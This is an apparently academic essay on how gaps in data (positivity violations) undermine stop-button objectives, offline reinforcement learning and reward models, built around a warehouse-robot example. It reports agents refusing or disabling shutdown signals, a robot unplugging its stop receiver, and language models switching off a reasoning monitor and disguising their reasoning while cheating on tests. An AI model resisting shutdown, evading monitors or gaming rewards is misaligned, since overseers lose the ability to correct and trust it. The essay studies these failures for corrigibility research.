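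Suppose supervisors have sometimes left the robot alone at spills of one or two litres but never at larger ones. Before seeing any data, the analyst's uncertainty about the value of a day when the robot is left alone at a spill has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the log determines the value at two litres exactly and $\ell$ is 1 litre, the standard deviation is about 0.14 at 2.5 litres and nearly 0.3 at four litres, so the log provides almost no information about four-litre spills. If $\ell$ is 10 litres, the standard deviation at four litres is only 0.06.

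Zhu (2022), in *Causal Inference Methods For Addressing Positivity Violations And Bias*, describes the method as a way to handle practical positivity violations. Zhu compared it with alternatives in simulations and applied it to data on female patients from a study of heart catheters. Its wider intervals are an advantage over methods that extrapolate without widening their intervals, but the width depends on how similar the cases are assumed to be.

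In *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026) measure extrapolation by the negative weights in an estimator. Many estimators, including regression, are weighted sums $\sum w_i Y_i$ of the observed outcomes, and some of the weights can be negative. Suppose uninterrupted days are worth 0.8 with a one-litre spill and 0.7 with a two-litre spill. A straight line through these points predicts $3 \times 0.7 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.5$ for a four-litre spill. The weight of −2 on the one-litre spill is a sign that the estimate relies on the line continuing past two litres. The estimate is also noisy. If the two averages have independent errors of equal size, its error is about 3.6 times as large. An analyst who forbids negative weights would use the nearest point and predict 0.7, which assumes that two more litres make no difference.

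Arbour and colleagues allow negative weights but charge for them. For a target case with features $x^*$, they choose weights that minimise

$$\left\|\sum_i w_i X_i - x^*\right\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i w_i^2 + \gamma\sum_{i:\,w_i<0}|w_i|\,\|X_i\|^{\alpha}.$$

The first term is the mismatch between the weighted cases and the target. The second limits noise, and the third penalizes negative weights, more heavily for cases far from the origin of the feature scale. Here $\alpha$ describes how smooth the outcome is and is unrelated to trimming. With $\gamma = 0$ the analyst can extrapolate freely, while a very large $\gamma$ rules out negative weights.

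They call the result a "bias-bias-variance" tradeoff because an estimate can have two kinds of bias as well as random noise. It can describe cases unlike the target or rely on a model with the wrong shape. Raising $\gamma$ reduces the second bias and increases the first.

In simulations by Arbour and colleagues, the target lay outside the range of ten training cases. When the true relationship was linear, error rose steadily with $\gamma$, so unpenalised extrapolation was best. When the relationship included a squared term and an interaction, error first fell and then rose, so a moderate $\gamma$ was best. The best $\gamma$ therefore depends on the shape of the relationship in the region without data. For this reason, they suggest reporting how the estimate changes across the whole range of $\gamma$ rather than trying to optimise it.

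Arbour and colleagues reanalysed a trial that assigned 1,271 people with opioid addiction to buprenorphine or methadone. They wanted to estimate which drug would better prevent relapse among Hispanic women with a history of amphetamine and benzodiazepine use, but the trial included few such women. With little or no penalty, the estimates agreed with linear regression and favoured methadone. As the penalty rose, they moved towards zero, and under some settings they changed sign and favoured buprenorphine. The trial therefore provides little support for choosing either drug for these women, and Arbour and colleagues recommend caution and more representative trials.

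### How irregular the outcome would have to be

A sensitivity analysis can also start from a trimmed result and work out what would overturn it. Ma and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, split the average effect into two contributions,

$$\tau = \tau_+ + \tau_-,$$

where $\tau_+$ comes from cases with enough overlap and $\tau_-$ from the cases that trimming would drop. They estimate $\tau_+$ in the usual way. For $\tau_-$, they calculate a worst-case interval over every outcome function whose steepness stays below a limit $L$, the Lipschitz condition that Khan and colleagues also used. They then raise $L$ until the combined interval no longer supports the finding. Adding the lower ends of the two intervals, and then the upper ends, gives an interval for the whole effect, provided that each is made slightly wider to allow for two possible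 misses.

In the litre example, an uninterrupted day is worth 0.7 at two litres and a stopped day is worth 0.1. Suppose an analyst concludes that leaving the robot alone is also better at four litres. This is false only if the value of an uninterrupted day falls by at least 0.6 over those two extra litres, or 0.3 per litre. That is at least three times as steep as the fall within the data, which was 0.1 per litre between one and two litres. An engineer who knows how high the robot's motor sits can judge whether such a steep fall is likely, which is easier than judging a trimmed estimate with no context.

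In real data, the observed steepness varies between pairs of cases. Ma and Namkoong fit a model where overlap is good, calculate the slopes between pairs of cases and use a high percentile as a guide to $L$. In their simulation, the 80th percentile gave an $L$ of about 5 and the 95th an $L$ of about 14. The smaller value could understate the uncertainty, while the larger one gave reliable coverage. They could check coverage only because they knew the true effect, so an analyst with real data has to choose a percentile without that check.

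The method gave much narrower intervals than a worst-case analysis of the whole data set because it makes worst-case assumptions only about cases with poor overlap. This advantage shrinks as the share of the population with poor overlap grows.

### A check against a randomised experiment

Ma and Namkoong also tested the methods on data from an experiment in which the true effect could be estimated. In 1988 and 1989, Pennsylvania studied cash bonuses for finding work by randomly assigning about 15,000 people claiming unemployment benefits to a control group or one of six treatment groups. Ma and Namkoong took 539 people from two of the groups. A simple comparison of averages gave an effect of −0.2 on the logarithm of time out of work, or about 18% less time.

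They then used these people's data to create an observational dataset with poor overlap. A machine-learning model predicted how much the treatment would affect each person, and those with the largest and smallest predicted effects received propensity scores close to zero. In the main version, about 17% of people had scores between 0.005 and 0.03. Because the original experiment randomised everybody, it still provided evidence about the effect on people whom trimming would remove.

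As overlap worsened, the trimmed estimate moved away from −0.2, and its confidence interval stopped including that value. Coverage over 100 repetitions fell substantially. The worst-case interval for the dropped people included their contribution to the effect, even with $L$ at only the 80th percentile of the observed slopes. It was appropriately wider than the trimmed interval, since the data contain so little about these people.

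Trimming did well in Liu and colleagues' simulation and badly here largely because the two studies judged it against different effects. Liu and colleagues used the effect among the people who remained after trimming, while Ma and Namkoong used the effect among everyone. The benchmark of −0.2 is also an estimate from a few hundred people, so it is too imprecise to distinguish methods with similar results. Ma and Namkoong's test was deliberately hard on trimming, since the people trimmed were those with the most unusual effects. But the same thing happens in the warehouse, where supervisors stop the robot at spills because carrying on would go unusually badly.

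## Experiments on trained agents and reward models

A learning agent produces its own data, unlike an analyst working from old records. As it gets better at stopping on request, it therefore collects less data on what happens when it continues.

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, trained agents on an objective with this property. The objective scores an agent by how well its work would go if the agent refused to be stopped, and rewards the agent for not refusing.

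### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson adds a choice to every action. The agent can refuse or accept any update that people send while it acts, and refusing costs it nothing. An update is a change to the agent's goal, and a shutdown counts as one. Write $a_0$ for an action combined with refusal and $a_1$ for the same action combined with acceptance. Let $Q_G(s,a_0)$ be the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal $G$ if it took the action in situation $s$, refused updates and went on pursuing $G$. Hudson replaces the original reward with

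$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \delta\, I(i=1), \qquad \delta > 0.$$

The agent maximises only this immediate reward, so all the long-term planning happens inside the prediction $Q_G$. The constant $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose the warehouse robot can either start work immediately or first unplug the receiver for stop signals. Unplugging it lowers the day's value from 0.80 to 0.75. Supervisors send a stop signal on half of all days, and a stopped day is worth 0.10. The bonus is 0.01.

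| Robot's choice | Score under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start work, refuse stops | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Start work, accept stops | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Unplug the receiver, refuse stops | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unplug the receiver, accept stops | 0.75 | 0.76 |

A robot with the original goal and no way to refuse would unplug the receiver, because unplugging it is worth 0.75 and leaving it plugged in is worth 0.45. If the robot can refuse without a penalty, unplugging loses it 0.05. Under the new reward, accepting and refusing then earn the robot the same amount, so the bonus determines which it chooses.

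Utility indifference also credits an agent with the value of carrying on, but it averages only over the futures in which nobody presses the button. Hudson's prediction covers every future that could follow a refusal, so at a spill it would include the 99 cases in which the liquid is a chemical as well as the one in which it is water.

Hudson's main theorem (Theorem 3.1) applies to any goal $G$ that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. It shows that the transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that a guarantee that the goal would survive every update sent through official channels would not change which actions are best. The theorem also shows that, if outcomes depend on the agent's actions and not on its goal, apart from the chance that the goal survives, the transformed agent has an optimal policy that earns as much under $G$, up to the first update request, as an agent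 that simply pursues $G$.

Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better under $G$ when the agent's goal is sure to persist, and that the agent lets people override an action halfway through. The agent gains nothing by tampering with its goal, because it receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. If designers can list the actions that create agents without these properties, a large enough penalty keeps the agent from taking them. However, the agent has no reason to avoid sabotage that doesn't reduce its reward, so Hudson advises ensuring that disrupting update channels reduces it at least slightly.

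The requirement that refusal carry no penalty is harder to meet outside a model. Supervisors who see a robot ignore a stop signal may cut the power, as they did when Taylor's die jammed the button. $Q_G$ would then favour locking the fuse box first. The robot that accepts the signal would lock it too, since it takes the same actions apart from the refusal. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its guarantee covers only official channels.

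### Two small worlds and a prompt

Hudson's first experiment used a gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles. The agent earned 32 points for reaching a goal, but on the way it had to cross two tiles that each sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. Only one tile was an official channel. The agent could disable either tile by pushing a button, and it could refuse the official signal. Hudson wanted it to disable only the unofficial tile, then head for the goal, shutting down if the official signal came.

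Five kinds of agent trained in this world, with 64 runs of each. These are the results when both tiles were active at the start:

| Agent | Accepted official shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the official signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Standard, with 2 points for shutting down | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Standard, with 128 points for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
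| Transformed goal | 89% | 0% | 3% |

The signal came only 90% of the time, which limited how often agents could accept it, and the transformed agents came close to that limit. They also reached the goal in every run that began with the official signal disabled. As expected from the warehouse example, the agents that could not refuse usually disabled the signal.

Only 9% of the agents with the 128-point reward shut down, even though shutting down earned them four times as much as reaching the goal. Their incentives can't explain this, so training must have failed to teach them which action earned the most. Before the main training, every agent had practised on 512 episodes in which it always refused shutdown, and 1,024 further episodes may have been too few to undo the habit. The transformed agents had far more practice because they earned an 8-point bonus whenever they chose to accept, whether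 or not a signal came. Part of their advantage therefore probably comes from more frequent feedback and not from the counterfactual prediction.

The second experiment is a better comparison. Agents earned a point for each piece of fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Standard agents accepted updates about 5% of the time. Agents that could not refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit. They picked 0.3 pieces of it per episode, compared with 7.8 for standard agents, and also gathered a third less ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted an update in 95% to 98% of episodes, depending on the amount of fruit. Agents given a large reward for updating accepted nearly as often where fruit was plentiful (96%), but less often where it was scarce (74%).

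Hudson then tried the idea on three language models, with 64 coding tasks each. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests a program can pass only by cheating. The prompt told the models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected the plan. When their goal was to pass without getting caught and they could switch the monitor off with a command, they did so in 73.4% of runs. When the prompt instead described the transformed goal, they did so in 1.0% of runs (2 of 192). Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated in about nine runs out of ten, as the prompt asked.

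The drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The second prompt told the models to "act as though you will disable the monitor" but not to disable it. A model could leave the monitor on just by following these instructions, without predicting the value of any action. Separating the two explanations would require a third prompt that kept the ordinary goal and added a plain request to leave the monitor alone. Hudson expects a more robust effect from applying the transformation in training, but the language-model experiment changed only the prompt.

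### When the refusals stop

Nobody can write down $Q_G(s,a_0)$ for a realistic task, so the agent has to learn it. Hudson uses a standard actor-critic neural network, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts their value. The critic needs examples of refusals and what followed them, but the bonus trains the actor to stop refusing. The agent thus creates its own positivity violation, a practical one while refusals are becoming rare and a structural one once they stop.

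This problem does not arise in the many situations where nobody sends an update. Accepting and refusing then lead to the same outcomes, so Hudson lets the critic use data from either one to learn about both. In the warehouse log, the 810 uninterrupted ordinary days would count as data on refusal. But supervisors send a stop signal at every spill, so a robot that always accepts would learn nothing about refusing during spills.

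Hudson's remedy is that, early in training, an action labelled "accept" leads to acceptance only some of the time. The rest of the time the agent refuses, and the critic learns from the result. (Hudson writes that the probability of accepting decreases during training, but the method makes sense only if it increases.) An appendix suggests keeping a small chance of refusal so that these cases never disappear.

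Like Orseau and Armstrong's rule for interruptions, this restores support by having the robot sometimes ignore stop signals. Suppose the chance of refusal falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 1,000 spills. The robot then ignores about 500 stop signals, but only about five in the last hundred spills, so most of its data on refusals come from when it was clumsiest. If a new chemical arrives after those 1,000 spills, the robot will never refuse a stop near it. A permanent 1% chance of refusal would eventually provide data on the new chemical, but the stop button would then fail about once in every hundred spills.

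Neither gridworld put the critic in this position. In the first, the agents began with hundreds of episodes in which they always refused, and they were tested on the same four starting arrangements they had trained on. In the second, the network first trained on about 131,000 episodes that contained no updates and in which accepting and refusing were equivalent. Hudson reports what the agents did, but not how close their predictions came to the true value of refusing, either during training or after they stopped refusing.

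Experimenters could easily check this in a gridworld. They could wait until an agent had stopped refusing, add a new hazard that always triggers a stop signal, and force a copy to refuse. The gap between the critic's prediction and the result would measure how well the critic extrapolates. Without such a test, the high acceptance rates are evidence only that the bonus works, since an agent collects it even if its predictions are badly wrong.

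Wrong predictions would still affect what the agent does before anyone stops it, as they did for the compensated robot that kept returning to the spill. Hudson also worries that a critic might misreport its predictions to steer the actor, and proposes having two critics compete, as in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Here too, competition helps reduce misreporting but doesn't help when the critics lack the knowledge to predict correctly.

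### Why maximising favours gaps in a log

There is much more experimental evidence on a closely related problem. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed log and can't try anything out. Most methods learn a function $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the total future reward of action $a$ in situation $s$. After each logged step with reward $r$ that led to situation $s'$, Q-learning moves its prediction towards

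$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The maximum runs over every action the agent could take next, including actions that never appear in the log. A neural network returns a number for those too.

Suppose the network assigns a value of 0.9 to carrying on past a spill, and nothing in the log contradicts it. Driving down the aisle that leads to the spill then also gets a high value, and so does turning into that aisle, even if the log contains hundreds of such turns. An error in an empty cell can therefore spoil predictions for cases with plenty of data. The errors also add up. If every step overstates the next by 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the total overstatement approaches 1, the full value of a day.

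In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term "extrapolation error" for mistakes in a network's value estimates for unseen actions. They point out that these mistakes need not be biased initially. The network may underestimate as many unseen actions as it overestimates, but choosing the action with the highest estimate favours the overestimated ones. An agent that can act in the world tries those actions, gets less reward than predicted and lowers its estimates, but an agent trained only on a log can't correct them this way.

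*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019) reports experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent was trained normally while a second learned from exactly the same stream of data without controlling the robot. The second did much worse in every trial. Another agent learned from a million steps of an expert's behaviour, but it soon preferred actions the expert never took, and it failed. Training on a deliberately varied log didn't solve the problem either. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar failures on Atari video games, where the offline methods of the time did worse than the policy that had collected the data.

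Fujimoto and colleagues responded by restricting the agent to actions resembling those in the log. They proved that, in finite worlds without randomness, this version of Q-learning does at least as well as the logged policy from any situation in the log. The restriction is a little like trimming, but it removes options from the agent rather than cases from the analyst's data. On a spill day, the robot would be limited to what the log shows it doing.

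### How much pessimism helps

Pessimism keeps every action on the menu but scores the poorly documented ones low. In its simplest form, the agent maximises

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the ordinary estimate and the penalty $\Gamma$ is large where data are thin. Suppose the robot predicts 0.9 for driving past the spill, with a penalty of 0.5, and 0.6 for keeping clear, with a penalty of 0.05. The pessimistic scores are 0.40 and 0.55, so it keeps clear. This resembles acting on the lower end of worst-case bounds, though the penalty usually comes from a statistical model and not from the full range of possible outcomes.

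As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, agents that can explore usually add a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus sends them to unfamiliar places, where they collect data that correct it. Agents learning from a fixed log can't collect new data, so the same bonus would commit them to the actions they know least about. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced an influential pessimistic method and proved that, under certain conditions, its estimate of a policy's value is no higher than the true value.

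According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the guarantees for pessimism depend on how well the log covers the situations and actions that the best policy would visit, not on full coverage. If the best policy avoids spills, the robot needs good data on avoiding them and none on driving through them. But if driving past is best, the log doesn't cover the best policy, and the guarantee no longer ensures a result close to the best one.

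Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much pessimism reduces overestimation. Their method trains two networks to predict value and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. During training, it shifts each action the agent considers slightly towards one with a higher pessimistic value estimate. They added it to an existing method that imitates the logged actions. The gap below is the difference between predicted and actual reward. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

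| Simulated task | Gap without pessimism | Gap with pessimism | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah), average data | 133 | 17 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| Running, average and expert data | 341 | 16 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Medium maze (AntMaze) | 110 | 79 | 10.6 | 87.4 |
| Large maze | 111 | 64 | 0.2 | 65.2 |

More accurate predictions did not reliably produce better behaviour. In the running tasks, pessimism removed around nine-tenths of the gap or more but barely changed the score. In the mazes, it removed between a quarter and a half of the gap and turned failure into success. This is probably because an agent's choices depend on how it ranks actions. If it overrates all of them equally, it still chooses correctly, but a small error about one turn in a maze can send it the wrong way. Neither the gap nor the score can therefore substitute for the other in evaluating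 an objective that relies on predicted values.

The uncertainty measure can also miss errors, because two networks trained on the same log can give the same wrong estimate for an empty cell, in which case there is no penalty.

### The cost of never trying

Heavy pessimism can also prevent an agent from discovering that an unfamiliar option is better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The log contains only plays on one machine, which pays out half the time. The researchers trained a group of models on the log, and their predictions differed about ten times as much for the unseen machine as for the familiar one.

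An agent with a large enough penalty for disagreement always plays the familiar machine, even if the unseen machine pays every time. In that case, it would win about 50 of 100 plays when it could have won them all. The alternative agent has no penalty and treats each model as a world it might be in, maximising its average reward across them. It tries the unseen machine a few times and then stays with the better machine. It loses a little reward this way if the unseen machine is worse, but gains a lot if it is better.

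For a robot at a spill, however, playing the unseen slot machine corresponds to carrying on after a stop signal. An agent that learns by trying this has to disobey, and one trial may do more harm than losing a coin. The agent's initial beliefs about the unseen option also come from chance differences between a set of neural networks, because the log contains no data on that option.

On 12 standard data sets of walking and running, the agent without a penalty averaged 80.1, close to the best pessimistic method's 83.6. Small penalties made little difference, while the largest lowered the agent's average to 57.4. Results varied widely between data sets, and on one set of Hopper data a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Across all 33 data sets, Ni and colleagues' agent was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 with low-quality data, 5 of the 7 with middling data and moderate coverage,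 and only 3 of the 15 with middling data and narrow coverage.

Removing the penalty also brought overestimation back unless the agent planned far ahead. The agent learned partly from futures simulated by its world models, and it stopped a simulation when the models' predictions differed too much. When simulations were cut off early, it had to rely on its own value predictions for everything that came later. Its average score on the same 12 data sets then fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and its predicted values were far above what it achieved.

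These scores also depend on data from outside the logs. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers commonly choose a method's settings by running the resulting policies in the real test environment, often without recording how many runs they needed. Ni and colleagues report doing this, choosing two settings for each data set by final performance. Although the agent learns offline, these runs give its designer new data, including data on actions missing from the logs.

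To count this hidden information, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies with each of several methods and simulated designers who could test eight of them for a limited number of episodes. No method did well on all nine data sets. Of the two strongest, one led on five data sets and the other on four, each for at least one number of test episodes. Three methods that learn a world model did worse than plain imitation on every task except walking and running. On some data sets, more testing led the designers to choose worse policies for a while, because a few mediocre policies occasionally scored very high and looked best after one or two trials.

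In the warehouse, each of the designer's tests would be a real spill with the stop signal ignored. Benchmark results that rely on unlimited testing are therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would do there. Scores after zero or very few tests are a fairer comparison, and the methods are noticeably less dependable under that limit.

### Overlap in preference data

Language models learn much of their behaviour from human preferences, and gaps in those data cause similar trouble. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt. A reward model $r$ learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula

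$$\Pr[y \text{ preferred to } y'] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ and $y'$ are the responses. Further training then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply the three conditions of causal inference to this procedure. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. Strict positivity would require every possible prompt and pair of responses to have some chance of appearing, which is unrealistic for a data set of ordinary size. They therefore propose a weaker condition, under which only combinations of a few underlying features, such as a text's topic, length and accuracy, need to appear, if those features determine how people judge the text. When people's own aims affect both what they ask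 and what they prefer, each combination must also have some chance of appearing for each kind of person.

They tested the weaker condition on a public set of responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and hid both scores from the reward model. They varied how strongly truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated across four training sets of 15,000 comparisons. They then tested each model on new comparisons like its training data, and on comparisons in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

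| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar comparisons | Accuracy when the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem is hard to detect from accuracy on the ordinary test, which drops by less than two points. To learn how people trade one feature off against the other, the model needs comparisons in which the features conflict. If the differences follow a normal distribution, these comparisons make up half of the data at a correlation of 0 but only about 14% at 0.9, so their number falls from 7,500 to roughly 2,150. This practical violation is realistic, because the correlation in the full data set is 0.63.

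Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment removed overlap altogether. It was based on a data set in which some people wrote ordinary requests and judged how helpful the responses were, while others tried to provoke harmful responses and judged how harmless the model was. Nobody judged the helpfulness of responses to the provoking prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version with artificial labels for these missing judgements, so they could choose how many to include among 30,000 training comparisons. They compared a basic reward model, one with a separate output for each aim, and one that was also designed to discard any trace of which aim went with which prompt.

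| Share of mismatched cases in training | Basic model | Separate outputs | Separate outputs, trace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

The figures are accuracies on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. With no overlap, all three models did only slightly better than guessing, and the most elaborate design did worst. With 3,000 mismatched cases in training, the ranking reversed. The elaborate design gained 5.4 points, more than half its gain from 15,000 cases. A better architecture thus helped when there was a little overlap but could not make up for having none.

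These numbers may not hold elsewhere. The missing judgements were artificial, and the reward models were small networks on top of a fixed language model. They also received a label for each person's aim, which real systems seldom have. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured only how well the reward models predict choices. They didn't train a language model against these models, which is when maximisation would start to exploit the errors.

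### When a policy leaves the data behind

That step can move the responses away from anything people have judged. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this shift among the main practical problems with preference data, along with raters' tendency to find longer answers more helpful. The two problems can combine. Suppose raters compared answers of up to 400 words, and the reward model learned a value of 0.5 for 200 words and 0.7 for 400. If it extrapolates linearly, an answer of 1,200 words gets 1.5, and the language model learns to write at that length. The raters might have found such answers tedious, but they never compared any that long.

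Held-out comparisons would not reveal the error, because they too stop at 400 words. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies of reward models that high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not ensure that a policy trained against the model will behave well. It notes that researchers increasingly judge reward models by the policies they produce.

Pessimism could help here as it does for robots, by lowering the predicted reward of unfamiliar responses, but it requires a usable measure of uncertainty. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that reward models are especially uncertain far from their training data, and that averaging over many people hides whether those people agreed. This matters for pessimism because a model can be unsure either because it has few comparisons or because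 raters disagree, and more data of the same kind will resolve only the first problem. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many designers would prefer to train the policy directly, without a separate reward model. How to account for reward uncertainty in that case is still an open problem.

Designers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that people judge the responses it now produces. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would choose these comparisons deliberately. For a given prompt, a designer would generate two responses that differ in a single feature, concentrate on cases where the reward model is least certain, and ask people for their reasons. This is much easier with text than with spills, since reading an unwelcome answer seldom hurts anybody. But according to the argument for personalised preferences, the largest efforts collect hundreds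 of thousands of judgements, a tiny fraction of what billions of users and their situations would require.

New comparisons drawn from the current policy lack examples of behaviour that policy never produces, the same gap that affects Hudson's critic. A model that has learned always to stop when asked will produce no examples of continuing, however many rounds of feedback follow. Designers would have to write those examples themselves or take them from an older model. Raters could then say which behaviour they prefer, but not how continuing would have turned out, a limit that also applies to Christiano's consultations.

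## Which statistical remedies carry over to objectives

Statisticians designed trimming, bounds and the other remedies for reporting estimates, whereas an agent with a stop-button objective chooses its behaviour to maximise an estimate. This difference matters in three ways.

An analyst works with cases that already exist, but an agent's policy affects which cases arise. If a remedy gives less weight to some kind of case, the agent has less reason to avoid causing cases of that kind.

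An AI that maximises an estimate also tends to choose actions whose value is overestimated, as the simulated robots trained on fixed logs did. An analyst, by contrast, can hope that overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel.

An analyst can decline to estimate effects for cases the data don't cover, as when a study of metformin leaves out patients with severe kidney disease. A robot beside a spill doesn't have that option, because even standing still has consequences.

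### Two policies and one empty cell

Suppose the warehouse robot can follow one of two policies. Under policy A, it drives carefully, spills happen on 10% of days, and an ordinary day without a stop is worth 0.8. Under policy B, it drives fast and knocks containers over, so spills happen on 50% of days, but an ordinary day without a stop is worth 0.9. Under both policies, supervisors try to stop the robot at every spill and on 10% of ordinary days, and a stopped day is worth 0.1.

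The robot maximises tailcalled's $V_f$ term, the value of its work if nobody tried to stop it. With $x$ for the value of an uninterrupted spill day, the two scores are

$$V_f(A) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1x = 0.72 + 0.1x,$$

$$V_f(B) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5x = 0.45 + 0.5x.$$

Policy A is better whenever $x$ is below 0.675. The log contains no information about $x$, so the choice of policy depends on what the designers assume about it.

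| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | 0.80 | 0.90 | B |
| Overlap weights | 0.80 | 0.90 | B |
| Extrapolation from ordinary days | 0.80 | 0.90 | B |
| Worst-case bound | 0.72 | 0.45 | A |
| Halving the odds of a stop attempt | 0.70 | 0.48 | A |

An analyst who trims and reports 0.90 for policy B correctly describes the ordinary days that remain. Used as an objective, the same figure lets the robot cause spills without lowering its score. A policy that caused spills on 99 days in 100 and earned 0.91 on the other day would score higher than both A and B. Dividing by all the days instead of the remaining ones would give the worst-case scores, 0.72 for A and 0.45 for B.

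Another weakness of overlap weights is that they favour cases in which people might have gone either way, and an agent can influence how undecided people are. Suppose half of all days are worth 0.9 if the robot is not stopped and the other half are worth 0.3, and on every day supervisors are equally likely to stop the robot or leave it alone. The weighted average is 0.6. If the robot behaves so alarmingly on the worse days that supervisors stop it 95% of the time, those days lose most of their weight and the average rises to 0.80, although no day has become better.

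Designers can include a penalty for missing data when they extrapolate. If they subtract $\Gamma$ from the predicted value of each uninterrupted spill day, A scores $0.8 - 0.1\Gamma$ and B scores $0.9 - 0.5\Gamma$, so the robot switches to A once $\Gamma$ exceeds 0.25. They can't tell from the log whether 0.25 is too much or too little. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for predictions that rest on untenable assumptions. He also objects to the habit of picking the simplest theory that fits the data, since he knows of no serious reason to think that simpler theories are more often true. A robot that treats spill days like ordinary days follows this habit.

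Even a small intervention can create conditions that the data barely cover. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, studied pesticides and high blood pressure among women in California's Salinas Valley. Exposures to five of the seven pesticide classes were highly correlated with one another (0.70 to 0.88), so lowering one class alone can produce a mixture that hardly any woman was exposed to. tailcalled's simulation similarly removes people's wish to press the button while leaving the spill and their alarm in place.

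Koo and colleagues kept the original question and used a Lipschitz condition to bound the unsupported part. Their analysis and a standard one that assumed positivity led to different conclusions about whether one poorly supported change in exposure affects the risk.

### What the worst case costs

Acting on the worst case leads to policy A, which is the right choice unless uninterrupted spills are fairly harmless. But acting on the worst case can also be too cautious. Suppose a third policy never causes spills and is certain to be worth 0.75. The robot would choose it over A, which is worth 0.72 in the worst case but could be worth as much as 0.82.

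A bigger problem is that the result depends on the lowest value the designers allow for an uninterrupted spill day, even when the log stays the same. So far that minimum has been 0. If the designers raise it to 0.7, the worst cases become 0.79 for A and 0.80 for B, and the robot chooses B. If they lower it to −8, because somebody might be badly hurt, A's worst case is −0.08, and the robot does better by staying parked all year if a parked day is worth 0.

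Economists call the worst-case rule maximin. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that ignoring all the data is optimal under maximin in a large class of problems. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats an older complaint that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic, and uses minimax regret instead. This rule minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the difference between what the best choice would have yielded and what the actual choice yields.

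If $x$ is 1, choosing A loses 0.13 compared with B. If $x$ is 0, choosing B loses 0.27 compared with A. Minimax regret therefore also ranks A above B, but it ranks randomising between them higher still. A robot that follows B with probability 0.325 and A otherwise has a maximum expected regret of about 0.09. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave enough undetermined, every minimax-regret rule sometimes randomises. That may be acceptable for a job-training programme, but in the warehouse it means spills on 23% of days to hedge against the possibility that spills do no harm. The rule also depends on the highest value the scale allows. If an uninterrupted spill day could be worth 2, the maximum regret from A would be 0.53, and a robot that had to pick one policy would pick B.

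Pessimism has worked better in ordinary policy learning, where the score depends on what actually happens. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) prove in *Policy learning "without" overlap* that a learner which chooses the policy with the highest lower confidence limit on its value needs good data only on the best policy, much as in offline reinforcement learning.

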